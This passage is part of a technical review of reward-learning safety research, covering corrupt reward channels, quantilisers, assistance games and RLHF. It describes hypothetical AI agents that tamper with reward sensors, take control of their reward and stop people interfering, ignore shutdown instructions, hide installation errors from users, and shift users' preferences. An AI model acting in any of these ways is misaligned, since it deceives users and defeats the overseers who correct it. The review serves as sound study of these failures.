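- If the coin selects R′, it learns R′ + T = (1/2)R + (1/2)R′.

These average to R, so the agent can no longer shift the expected reward function by choosing a′. But (3/2)R − (1/2)R′ is not a mixture of the two original functions. If R counts cups of tea and R′ counts cups of coffee, an agent that learns this function gains 1.5 for each cup of tea and loses 0.5 for each cup of coffee. It would pour coffee away, although neither R nor R′ treats coffee as bad. In the other case, the evidence points entirely to coffee, but the agent values both drinks equally.

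The correction also does not change a process that is already unriggable, even if the agent behaves badly under it. The chess agent that can swap its two goals before a coin toss expects the same average goal whether or not it swaps them. T is therefore zero, and the agent still swaps the goals and loses on purpose. The counterfactual method handles this case better. If the default is not to swap, the agent's goal is the one it would have had without the swap. If the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the agent swapped, that goal matches the agent's side, and the agent plays to win.

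### Two ways of writing down the same problem

Armstrong's comparison of the two formalisms shows that one can largely translate between them. In the history-based formalism, a single rule ρ takes the complete history and returns probabilities for reward functions. The causal formalism splits each observation into data, which are evidence about the reward function, and a state, which the reward function scores. The agent's rule for estimating the reward function from the data corresponds to ρ. The user's true reward function Θ\* has its own node in the causal diagram but is part of the environment in the history-based formalism, because the agent never sees it directly.

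Ryan Carey distinguishes between having no individual effect and having no average effect. A causal influence diagram can express the absence of an individual effect by leaving out an arrow, but it cannot show that effects cancel on average. In the example of the child whose four possible pairs of parents are equally likely, the diagram needs a path from the choice of parent to the reward function, even though the average effect is zero. This process would therefore fail the graphical test but pass the test for unriggability.

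The graphical test is the more useful warning here. According to the post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, processes that are unriggable but not uninfluenceable generally stop being unriggable if the agent can gain extra information, as the child does from its mother's diary.

Everitt and colleagues define uninfluenceable learning as learning whose *expected* output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to unriggability. Their two designs are still uninfluenceable in the stronger sense, as Armstrong and colleagues confirm for an earlier version of their paper.

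### The causal model and the words in it

Both formalisms need a correct causal model, not just accurate predictions. The goal-swapping chess agent illustrates this, though neither paper discusses the case. Suppose the agent uses the counterfactual method with not swapping as the default. If, in its causal model, the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does, it plays to win. If, in its model, swapping reverses how the coin lands, it swaps and loses on purpose. Both models fit any record of past tosses equally well, and the repaired process is uninfluenceable under both.

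The designer also has to specify which parts of the world the nodes refer to. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards. The special squares in their grid are a reward function only because the designers interpret them that way. The child's definition of "asking" would similarly have to exclude playing a recording, and its definition of "parent" would have to exclude an impostor. Armstrong and colleagues class this as the symbol grounding problem, the problem of connecting symbols to the things they stand for, and leave it aside.

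Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a camera as changing the relation between the image and the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The designer has to specify those features. They don't define the relation in terms of the full state of the world because an agent could then hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens without it counting as tampering, since the camera would still show exactly what is in front of it.

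## When the evidence cannot reveal the true reward

An agent with no incentive to tamper with its evidence can still learn the wrong goal if the evidence is already corrupt. Everitt and Hutter assume that such accidental faults don't occur, but *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) allows for them. In one of its examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then always reads the maximum. The robot has to work out from its readings whether showers are valuable or its sensor is faulty.

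### Corrupt rewards and regret

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C and call the result a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, which is the inner reward of Everitt and Hutter's model. The agent observes

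R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

C leaves the reward unchanged in an honest state but turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent always knows which state it is in. It does not know R or C, only a class of CRMDPs that contains the real one.

The measure of performance is regret, the true reward an agent misses through not knowing its environment. Let G(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect in environment μ over t steps. Then

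Reg(μ, π) = max over π′ of G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π)

The worst-case regret of π is its largest regret across all environments in the class. If the robot spends 100 steps in a worthless shower when it could have earned 0.8 per step by baking cakes, its regret is 80, no matter how high its readings were.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the robot reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Its sensor may work in both rooms, or it may invert the reward in both, so that the kitchen is really worth 1 and the shower 0. The readings are the same in either case, so the robot behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 1 − f if the sensor works and f if the sensor inverts the reward. At least one of these is ½ or more.

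Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11) extends this to every class that contains all possible reward functions and all possible corruption functions. They pair each environment μ with a mirror image in which

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The two reversals cancel, so both environments produce the same observations. Any policy's true rewards in the two add up to t. Let M be the most true reward that a policy could get in μ, and m the least. The most it could get in the mirror image is then t − m, and the average regret of π over the pair is

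½[(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G))] = ½(M − m)

where G is short for G(μ, π). M − m is the largest regret that any policy could have in μ. If we choose the μ for which it is greatest, it follows that the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half of the worst possible.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption. A short calculation that is not in their paper supports this for a world where the agent can move freely among n states with true rewards between 0 and 1. If every observed reward is 0, the agent's behaviour cannot depend on the true rewards, and there is some state where it spends at most 1/n of its time. If the true reward is 1 in that state and 0 in the others, the agent's regret per step is at least 1 − 1/n. An agent that divides its time evenly among the states never has a higher regret than this.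 With ten states, the best available guarantee is therefore a regret of 0.9 per step, close to the maximum of 1.

### A Bayesian under generous assumptions

The obvious response is to limit the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made certain states safe, such as those where the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes, and good states are plentiful. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them are worth ½ or more.

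They compare two Bayesian agents under these assumptions. One maximises expected observed reward. The other maximises expected *true* reward and uses observed rewards only as evidence, so it has no reason to seek out false ones. Theorem 16 shows that the second agent need not do much better than the first. In some classes of environments that satisfy all the assumptions, both agents have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

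Here is a version with six risky rooms, of which at most two are corrupt.

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

If the agent thinks faults are unlikely, it explores and then stays in room 6. In the last row, it earns 1/6 per step when it could have earned 1. A different prior might lead it to prefer room 4, but in another environment with the same readings, room 4 is worth 1/6 and room 1 is worth 1. The safe rooms don't help, because in the proof they all have the lowest reward and their readings carry no information about the risky ones.

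This result concerns the worst case. If the agent gives the last row a probability of 1%, and that probability is well founded, its expected regret is less than 0.01 per step. Its choice is the best one by its own beliefs, but if those beliefs are wrong, further experience will not correct them.

The post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* explains why an agent can do its best by one measure and badly by the other. Replacing the true reward with its expected value given the agent's observations leaves expected utility unchanged. But it changes the regret, because the ideal agent used for comparison would then know how the world behaves but act as if it did not know the true reward. By that more lenient standard, the agent in room 6 has no long-run regret.

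### Asking about the shower from the kitchen

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a high reward reading, no reading from another state can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s receives a reward reading for a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. Corruption still depends on where the agent is. For example, all the readings it receives in the shower may be false, but it can also learn the shower's reward from readings it receives in the kitchen.

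They prove (Theorem 19) that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if, for every state s′, at least one of the following holds:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state;
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

The agent can trust a reading from a safe state. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the observing states. At most q of them are corrupt, so with 2q + 1 observing states, most are uncorrupted, and their readings all agree.

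With q = 1, readings from three rooms are enough to determine the shower's true reward. Suppose the robot reads the shower's reward as 1 when the robot is in the shower and 0 when it is in the kitchen or the hall. The true reward must be 0, because a reward of 1 would require both the kitchen and the hall to be corrupt, and q = 1 allows only one corrupt room. With readings from only the shower and the kitchen, the vote would be tied. With q = 2, the robot needs five rooms.

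The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Another of their examples has two states, at most one of them corrupt, and from each state the agent receives a reading of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. Both readings must be right, because both states would have to be corrupt to give the same wrong reading. An ordinary reinforcement learner would receive the 0 only from the first state and the 1 only from the second, so it could rule out only the possibility that both readings were wrong.

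Once the true rewards are learnable, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward tends to zero (Theorem 20). This could take a very long time, since the proof lets the agent wander at random until it has collected every reading. For a grid of 25 squares with five actions, the proof's upper limit is about 76 quadrillion steps, though a sensible agent would explore much faster.

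Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare sources of evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns values from stories could plausibly meet it, because it can hear about any state from almost anywhere. An agent that receives careful human evaluations could too, because it can receive them in the laboratory.

An agent that infers a person's goal from her actions is a borderline case, because her actions in one state are informative mainly about the states she can reach from it. Consider an example with two states in which the agent, whenever it is in the second, sees the person apparently trying to stay there. She may prefer the second state, or she may prefer the first, with the agent misperceiving her action and her attempts to leave succeeding only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent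 considers such a fault unlikely, it settles in the second state, and if the fault is real, its regret is as high as possible.

The vote works because faults in different rooms are separate. If the person answering the robot's questions wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, she will give the same wrong answer in every room, and the majority answer will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that human error probably needs different assumptions from sensor failure. Their model also assumes that the corruption function never changes, so the agent cannot add to the corruption. A robot that could build a delusion box might corrupt more than q states, enough to outvote the uncorrupted ones. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open, along with the case where the agent's information about its own location is corrupt.

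### Choosing at random among good states

If an agent cannot get better evidence, it can limit its losses by optimising less hard. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which chooses at random from the best options instead of taking the very best. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

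Their guarantee needs a limit of q corrupt states, an environment that is easy in the sense above, and no safe states. Let n be the total number of states. If corruption only raises readings, at least (1 − δ)n states make the list, and at most q of them are corrupt. (Faults that lower readings do not break the bound, since each one uses up part of q.) In the worst case the corrupt states are worth 0 and the others exactly δ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

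δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)n))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives Theorem 23:

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent should set δ to about 0.97, and its regret is at most about 0.06. If one in 25 is corrupt, it should set δ to 0.8, and its regret is at most 0.36. The Bayesian agents could have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions.

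Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would pick. It would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random. The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that occasionally picks a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas an agent that picks between the two states at random avoids it half the time.

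Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid with one, two or four goal tiles. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps. The last column gives the expected true reward per step from choosing uniformly at random among all tiles with an observed reward of at least 0.8.

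| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile nearly all the time. The quantiliser did much better with two or four goal tiles, although its results varied widely between runs. With one goal tile, it earned far less reward than it would have by choosing evenly between that tile and the corrupt one, so it must have been on the corrupt tile much more than half the time. The guarantee of 0.64 for this value of δ doesn't apply to any of these grids, because the theorem requires good states to be plentiful and most tiles give almost no reward.

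The guarantee also requires that the agent can collect reward by standing still. Everitt and colleagues extend it to agents that must keep moving, by choosing among policies that draw their reward from different states. But the bound becomes weak if such an agent spends most of its time travelling, and they describe the design as unsuitable for practical use. They think a quantiliser might be less likely to tamper with its own reward channel, since tampering may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. This argument relies on there being few ways to tamper, because the quantiliser still counts a false reading of 1 as a good outcome.

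### Corruption that stands out

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them, which the designer specifies. They also assume that corrupt states are "spiky", meaning their observed rewards break this rule more than those of any honest state.

Suppose five rooms stand in a row, each a distance of 1 from the next, with readings of 1, 2, 9, 4 and 5. The middle room breaks the rule with all four others, which don't break it with one another. The detection algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and removes them from the top until no violations remain, so here it removes only the middle room. That room's true reward must be within 1 of both 2 and 4, so it is exactly 3, though neighbours usually give only a range.

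Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds all the corrupt states and no others. If some truly optimal policy avoids those states, an agent can find an optimal policy by using the lower end of each range as its reward. They tested this on two small grids. An agent that treated its observed rewards as correct earned a true reward of 48 per episode. Their agent reached the optimum of 64, but needed about twice as much training as an agent that could see the true rewards. It succeeded even on the grid where the best route passed through a corrupt square.

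Unlike the majority vote, this method needs no second view of the shower, but its success depends on the distance it uses. If the sensor fails gradually as the bathroom gets damper, the false rewards may be as smooth as true ones. A true reward that jumps, such as the one for winning a game, violates the smoothness assumption and could look like a fault.

### The message and what it refers to

These results all concern existing faults. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the same kind of ambiguity could give an advanced agent a reason to create new ones. If we send an agent a large reward because something in the world satisfies us, it may conclude that we were satisfied by sending the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrives whenever we are satisfied.

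In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models fit all the agent's past data equally well. Reward equals the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number the camera sees in the "proximal" model. The agent could tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, as the proximal model predicts. From then on, the best way to get reward would be to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody could ever interfere.

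Cohen's conclusion rests on six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that could separate the models are cheap.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward, and it is likely to find such a plan.
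6. It can beat weaker opponents, including the people who would try to stop it.

Some invented numbers show how the first four work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability p, earns 0.8 per step by honest work, and could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if that model is right. A test that costs one unit of reward is worthwhile if

p × 0.2 × T > 1

where T is the number of steps that remain. If p is 1%, the agent should run the test when it has more than 500 steps left. If p is one in a billion, it needs more than five billion steps. And an agent that cares only about its next five rewards should never run it, because the left-hand side cannot exceed 1.

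Cohen grants both kinds of exception. For a program that can only play chess, the hypothesis that it is rewarded for winning is far simpler than any model that includes a planet and a computer, and chess moves give it little means of experimenting on its operators. A sufficiently myopic agent would not behave this way either. (David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a more recent method, based on myopic optimisation, on the podcast AXRP (2025).) Cohen has also designed an agent that he thinks could be safe because it does not plan in the way his second premise describes, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do plan that way.

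A popular article on the paper in Startup Daily says that more energy can always reduce the risk of an asteroid or human interference damaging the camera, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy. The version in The Decoder concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

### Which premises to doubt

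Holding a piece of paper in front of the camera refutes the distal model only if the agent accepts the resulting reward as genuine. An agent that allowed for corruption, like the Bayesian in the six rooms, could keep the distal model and conclude that the paper had corrupted one reading. That conclusion would not help Cohen's agent, because its program maximises whatever number arrives and the two models are competing predictions of that number. So the argument applies most directly to agents built to maximise a signal, although Cohen and colleagues state it for any agent whose observations inform it about its goal.

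One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that rewards received while it is covered don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some way to tell the agent this, such as a button. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which is more complicated but still fits the evidence. He is interested in whether enough such steps could make the agent ignore the proximal model.

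The interviewers also ask why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off, so it would still have to stop them. He accepts that an agent unable to stop them would therefore have a reason to behave. He responds to the suggestion that other AI systems could stand guard by saying that if those systems also want reward, the agent could offer to secure theirs too. This reply is strong only if the guards satisfy the same premises. He leaves open whether agents this capable are near, and finds it plausible, though not likely, that they are 80 years away.

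Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the assumption that training produces an agent that seeks reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, for instance reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Reward during training selects among ways of behaving, and the resulting agent need not represent reward or care about it. One of Cohen's interviewers compares this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where no dog learns there was a competition. In 2023 Turner added a note that the post addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

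Cohen has two replies. He doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He also describes an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and must work out what counts as success in each. The agent must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation, whatever the observation is called. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen argues more generally that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test hypotheses about what leads to reinforcement, or they will fail at certain tasks.

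The second reply is better, but it covers fewer agents, because it applies only to those still working out their goal from a signal while they act. An agent that finished training with a settled goal, and never has to consult a score again, could be highly capable without ever asking where its reward came from. Cohen would say such an agent is already convinced of the distal model, which he thinks takes an enormous bias in that model's favour. Turner's argument gives a reason to think that training might supply that bias, at least with the methods his note mentions, but it does not show that the agent would settle on the goal its designers intended.

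## When the evidence comes from a person who can be influenced

In many designs, the agent learns what to want from a person's choices or approval instead of a reward signal. The person may misjudge what she sees or change her mind, so the agent can influence its evidence through her, without tampering with a sensor. The standard model of this situation is the assistance game, as formulated by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

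### A goal fixed before the game begins

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The value of θ is drawn at random before either of them acts. Only the person sees this value, but both know the prior distribution over θ, and both can observe the state of the world and each other's actions.

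The robot learns θ from what the person does. If π_H(a | h, θ) is the probability that a person with parameter θ takes action a after history h, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × π_H(a₁ | h₁, θ) × π_H(a₂ | h₂, θ) × …

with one factor for each of the person's actions. The robot's own actions contribute no factor, because they depend on θ only through what it has already seen. Since nothing the robot does can change the draw, its learning is uninfluenceable, but this is an assumption of the model and not something Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove about people. It holds in practice only if the robot has a correct π_H, the person's θ really is beyond its reach, and the prior includes the true reward function.

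A correct π_H removes the incentive for many of the tricks that Armstrong worried about. Suppose the household robot could threaten its owner into saying "coffee". A threatened owner says "coffee" whichever drink they want, so the factor is the same for every θ and the robot learns nothing from the answer. But if the robot has learned from experience that threats work and still interprets the answers with a π_H that leaves threats out, it has the same incentive as the robot that played itself a recording.

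A correct π_H is hard to write because people behave differently when a robot is learning from them. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.55 and the robot starts with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.1. From this the robot would learn only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 49.5 to her. She does better to make one of each, worth 1, because the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes she acts as if it weren't there therefore has the wrong model of her behavior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds that her best strategy generally depends on what the robot currently believes,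 which she can work out because she knows its prior.

Because the person and the robot share a reward, she has no motive to mislead it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a signalling game where the person sends the machine a message about her preferences. But a person with no reason to lie may still give a wrong answer out of politeness or by mistake, and π_H has to allow for that.

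### A prior that leaves out the truth

Early assistance games had about ten or fewer possible values of θ, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10⁴⁰⁰. A larger set makes the prior more likely to include the truth, but the formula that turns θ into rewards can still be wrong for every value in the set.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a small example. A person recommends an action and the machine decides whether to take it. Action a is worth 2 − 52θ and action a′ is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine calculates the value of a as 2 + 52θ. By that formula, a is better than a′ for both values of θ, so the machine always takes it. When θ is 1, the person loses 50. Even if the machine chooses perfectly whenever its formula is correct, the average result is

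0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × (−50) = −1.05

The person's objections don't help. The machine assumes that she recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Since it rates a as best whatever θ is, it treats a recommendation of a′ as a random pick and learns nothing from it. It ignores an instruction to shut down for the same reason.

If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can recommend a′ and then shutdown. A sound machine takes a′ and gets 1, and a faulty one shuts down and gets 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty machine can reach the same outcome by a route where the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes sound machines shut down too. Indifference methods, which compensate the machine for what it would lose, work if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse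 off and fail if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better off.

According to earlier theorems, machines in assistance games defer to people when it is useful to do so. Carey points out that these theorems assume the machine has the correct posterior for θ, which it cannot have if either the reward formula or the prior is wrong. The fault lies in the machine's model and not in an incentive to manipulate evidence, since the machine calculates that it would gain nothing by changing what the person says.

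### When the person sees only part of the world

In the original assistance game, both players see everything that matters except θ. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever restrict what she sees.

An action is observation-interfering if the assistant has another action that has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had the first could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the state of the world.

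In their main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can't tell her; it can only remove versions from the list. Suppose four are available and one will work. If she sees all four, she picks the right one with probability ¼, but if the assistant removes the three that won't work, she is certain to pick it. Every optimal pair of strategies for the user and the assistant therefore involves interference.

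A user who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the shorter list which version is compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, by comparing what the person could infer under each policy if she knew it. The table gives their results at both levels.

| Situation | Can an optimal assistant need to interfere? |
|---|---|
| The assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't | No |
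| The assistant has private information and no other way to share it | Yes in single actions, but never at the level of the policy |
| The assistant can tell her everything at no cost | No |
| The person chooses only by immediate reward | Yes, at both levels |
| The same, with free communication in both directions | No |
| The person makes random errors, more often when the options are close in value | Yes, at both levels |

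The proof for the first row starts with an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes. It replaces each interfering action with its more informative counterpart and has the person scramble the observation herself before acting on it. She then behaves as before, so the pair earns just as much. This doesn't work with the CUDA list because she doesn't know which versions to delete.

The fourth row comes closest to evidence manipulation. A user is choosing between two computers, and the assistant will later choose another for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer specialises in graphics processing and a little about who made its main processor. Both computers on offer lack the graphics hardware, but the assistant can make one of them look as if it has it. Suppose getting the type of computer she prefers is worth 10, getting the processor maker she prefers is worth 1, and the assistant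 initially thinks each preference is equally likely to go either way. If it shows her the truth, she gets the right maker now and has an even chance of getting the right type later, for an expected value of 1 + 5 = 6. If it deceives her, she has only an even chance of getting the right maker now, but her choice reveals which type she wants, so the assistant can choose it for her later, for an expected value of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

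The assistant deceives her to get better evidence about a θ that it can't change. Its learning is still uninfluenceable, and it doesn't prefer one conclusion over the other. The incentive to deceive her comes from how she chooses, so it disappears if she can tell the assistant which type she wants.

The case in the last row of the table requires no private information on either side. A user must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which option is better, so she expects that option to be worth 4. If she chooses each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected value, she earns an average of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she makes most of her mistakes when the better option is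 worth only 1, so the assistant does better to withhold it.

All these results apply to an assistant with the right goal and an accurate model of the person. The "no" entries also mean only that *some* optimal pair avoids interference, and a given assistant might not choose it. Emmons and colleagues add that communication takes people time and that they may not understand what an assistant tells them. So the fault in these cases lies in the person's limits and in how well the assistant models them. If the assistant underestimates how well she reads manuals, it may hide information she could have used.

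### When approval depends on appearances

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares pairs of behaviours, and the system infers each behaviour's total reward from her choices. It then trains a policy to maximise this inferred reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if she sees only part of each behaviour but the system assumes she sees all of it.

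Let s be the full sequence of states and G(s) its true total reward. The person forms a belief about which sequences could have produced what she saw, and judges by the average of G under that belief, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs(s). A policy π has a true value J(π), the average of G over the sequences it produces, and an apparent value J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the same sequences. If the observations are a deterministic function of the states, standard RLHF learns G_obs instead of G, so training maximises the apparent value.

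In their first example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA. The drivers alone are worth 1 and both packages are worth 11, but if the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which lowers that total to −5. If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. The table compares two cases. In the first, the user assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure, and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. In the second, the user assigns 0.9, and the installation succeeds one time in ten.

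| Policy | True value, trusting user | Apparent value | True value, suspicious user | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers only | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

For the trusting user, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. In general, if trying CUDA openly is the best policy and the extra penalty for a hidden failure is r, RLHF selects this policy whenever the user's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which here is 5/6. For the suspicious user, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but she would suspect a hidden failure, so RLHF selects a CUDA installation that will probably fail visibly.

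Lang and colleagues define both failures with two averages. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which the person overestimates the reward, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻(π) is the average amount by which she underestimates it.

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs.
- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J.

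Their Theorem 4.5 takes a policy π that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and a policy π\* that is best by true value but not by apparent value. If observations are deterministic, π must show at least one of the two failures relative to π\*. One can derive this from the identity

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Compared with π\*, π has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger. On the right-hand side, either E⁺ must be higher or E⁻ must be lower. A higher E⁺ with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with the lower J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) measures evaluation error as J_obs − J for agents whose evaluators don't have time to check the full record.

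The incentive is at fault here, because the system gains by hiding failures. This incentive arises because the system has a false model of what the person saw and the person doesn't account for how the policy behaves. If she knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. A user who knew that the assistant always hid errors would recognise every quiet log as a failure, and the apparent value of hiding errors would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3.

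Giving the system a correct model of her beliefs helps, but it isn't always enough. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices then determine G up to a constant and any change to the rewards that averages to zero under her belief for every possible observation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. If she thinks both cases are equally likely, her choices fit rewards of 11 for each just as well as rewards of 1 for open success and 21 for success with errors suppressed. A system that learned the second set would still hide errors.

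In four simulated settings, a learner with the correct model of the person's beliefs found the best policy three times, and the ordinary learner never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

### When the preferences themselves change

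So far θ has stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the system's actions change it. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, an action a leads from state s and preferences θ to new ones with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, and two reward functions may assign different rewards to the same event. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have. A policy influences the person if her preferences develop differently under it than they would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* optimal policy for it influences her.

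In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic settings with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the switch than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the switch, because the gain accumulates with every step and eventually exceeds the one-time loss.

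In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. The table lists eight objectives and what each permits.

| Whose preferences count | What the objective permits |
|---|---|
| Those held at each step | Converting Bob |
| Those held at the end | Converting Bob, even with a single step to plan for |
| Those held at the start | Keeping Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one; making Derek a miserable poet |
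| Those the person would have had without the system | Making Derek a poet; no help in improving his preferences beyond their natural course |
| Those held at each step, but the system may not alter their course | Often nothing except inaction |
| Those held now, for the next step only | Clickbait that lowers the user's later satisfaction |
| One set that somebody has declared correct | Whatever that set favours, including changing the person's preferences away from it |
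| All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often nothing except inaction |

The third row's objective resembles the design that scores the future by the present reward function, and the fourth row's resembles the counterfactual method. Both use a standard of evaluation that the system can't influence, so it can't gain by changing it. But Derek's original preferences favour a life as a poet, and leading that life changes what he wants. The system makes him a poet and keeps him one, although each step scores −10 under his new preferences.

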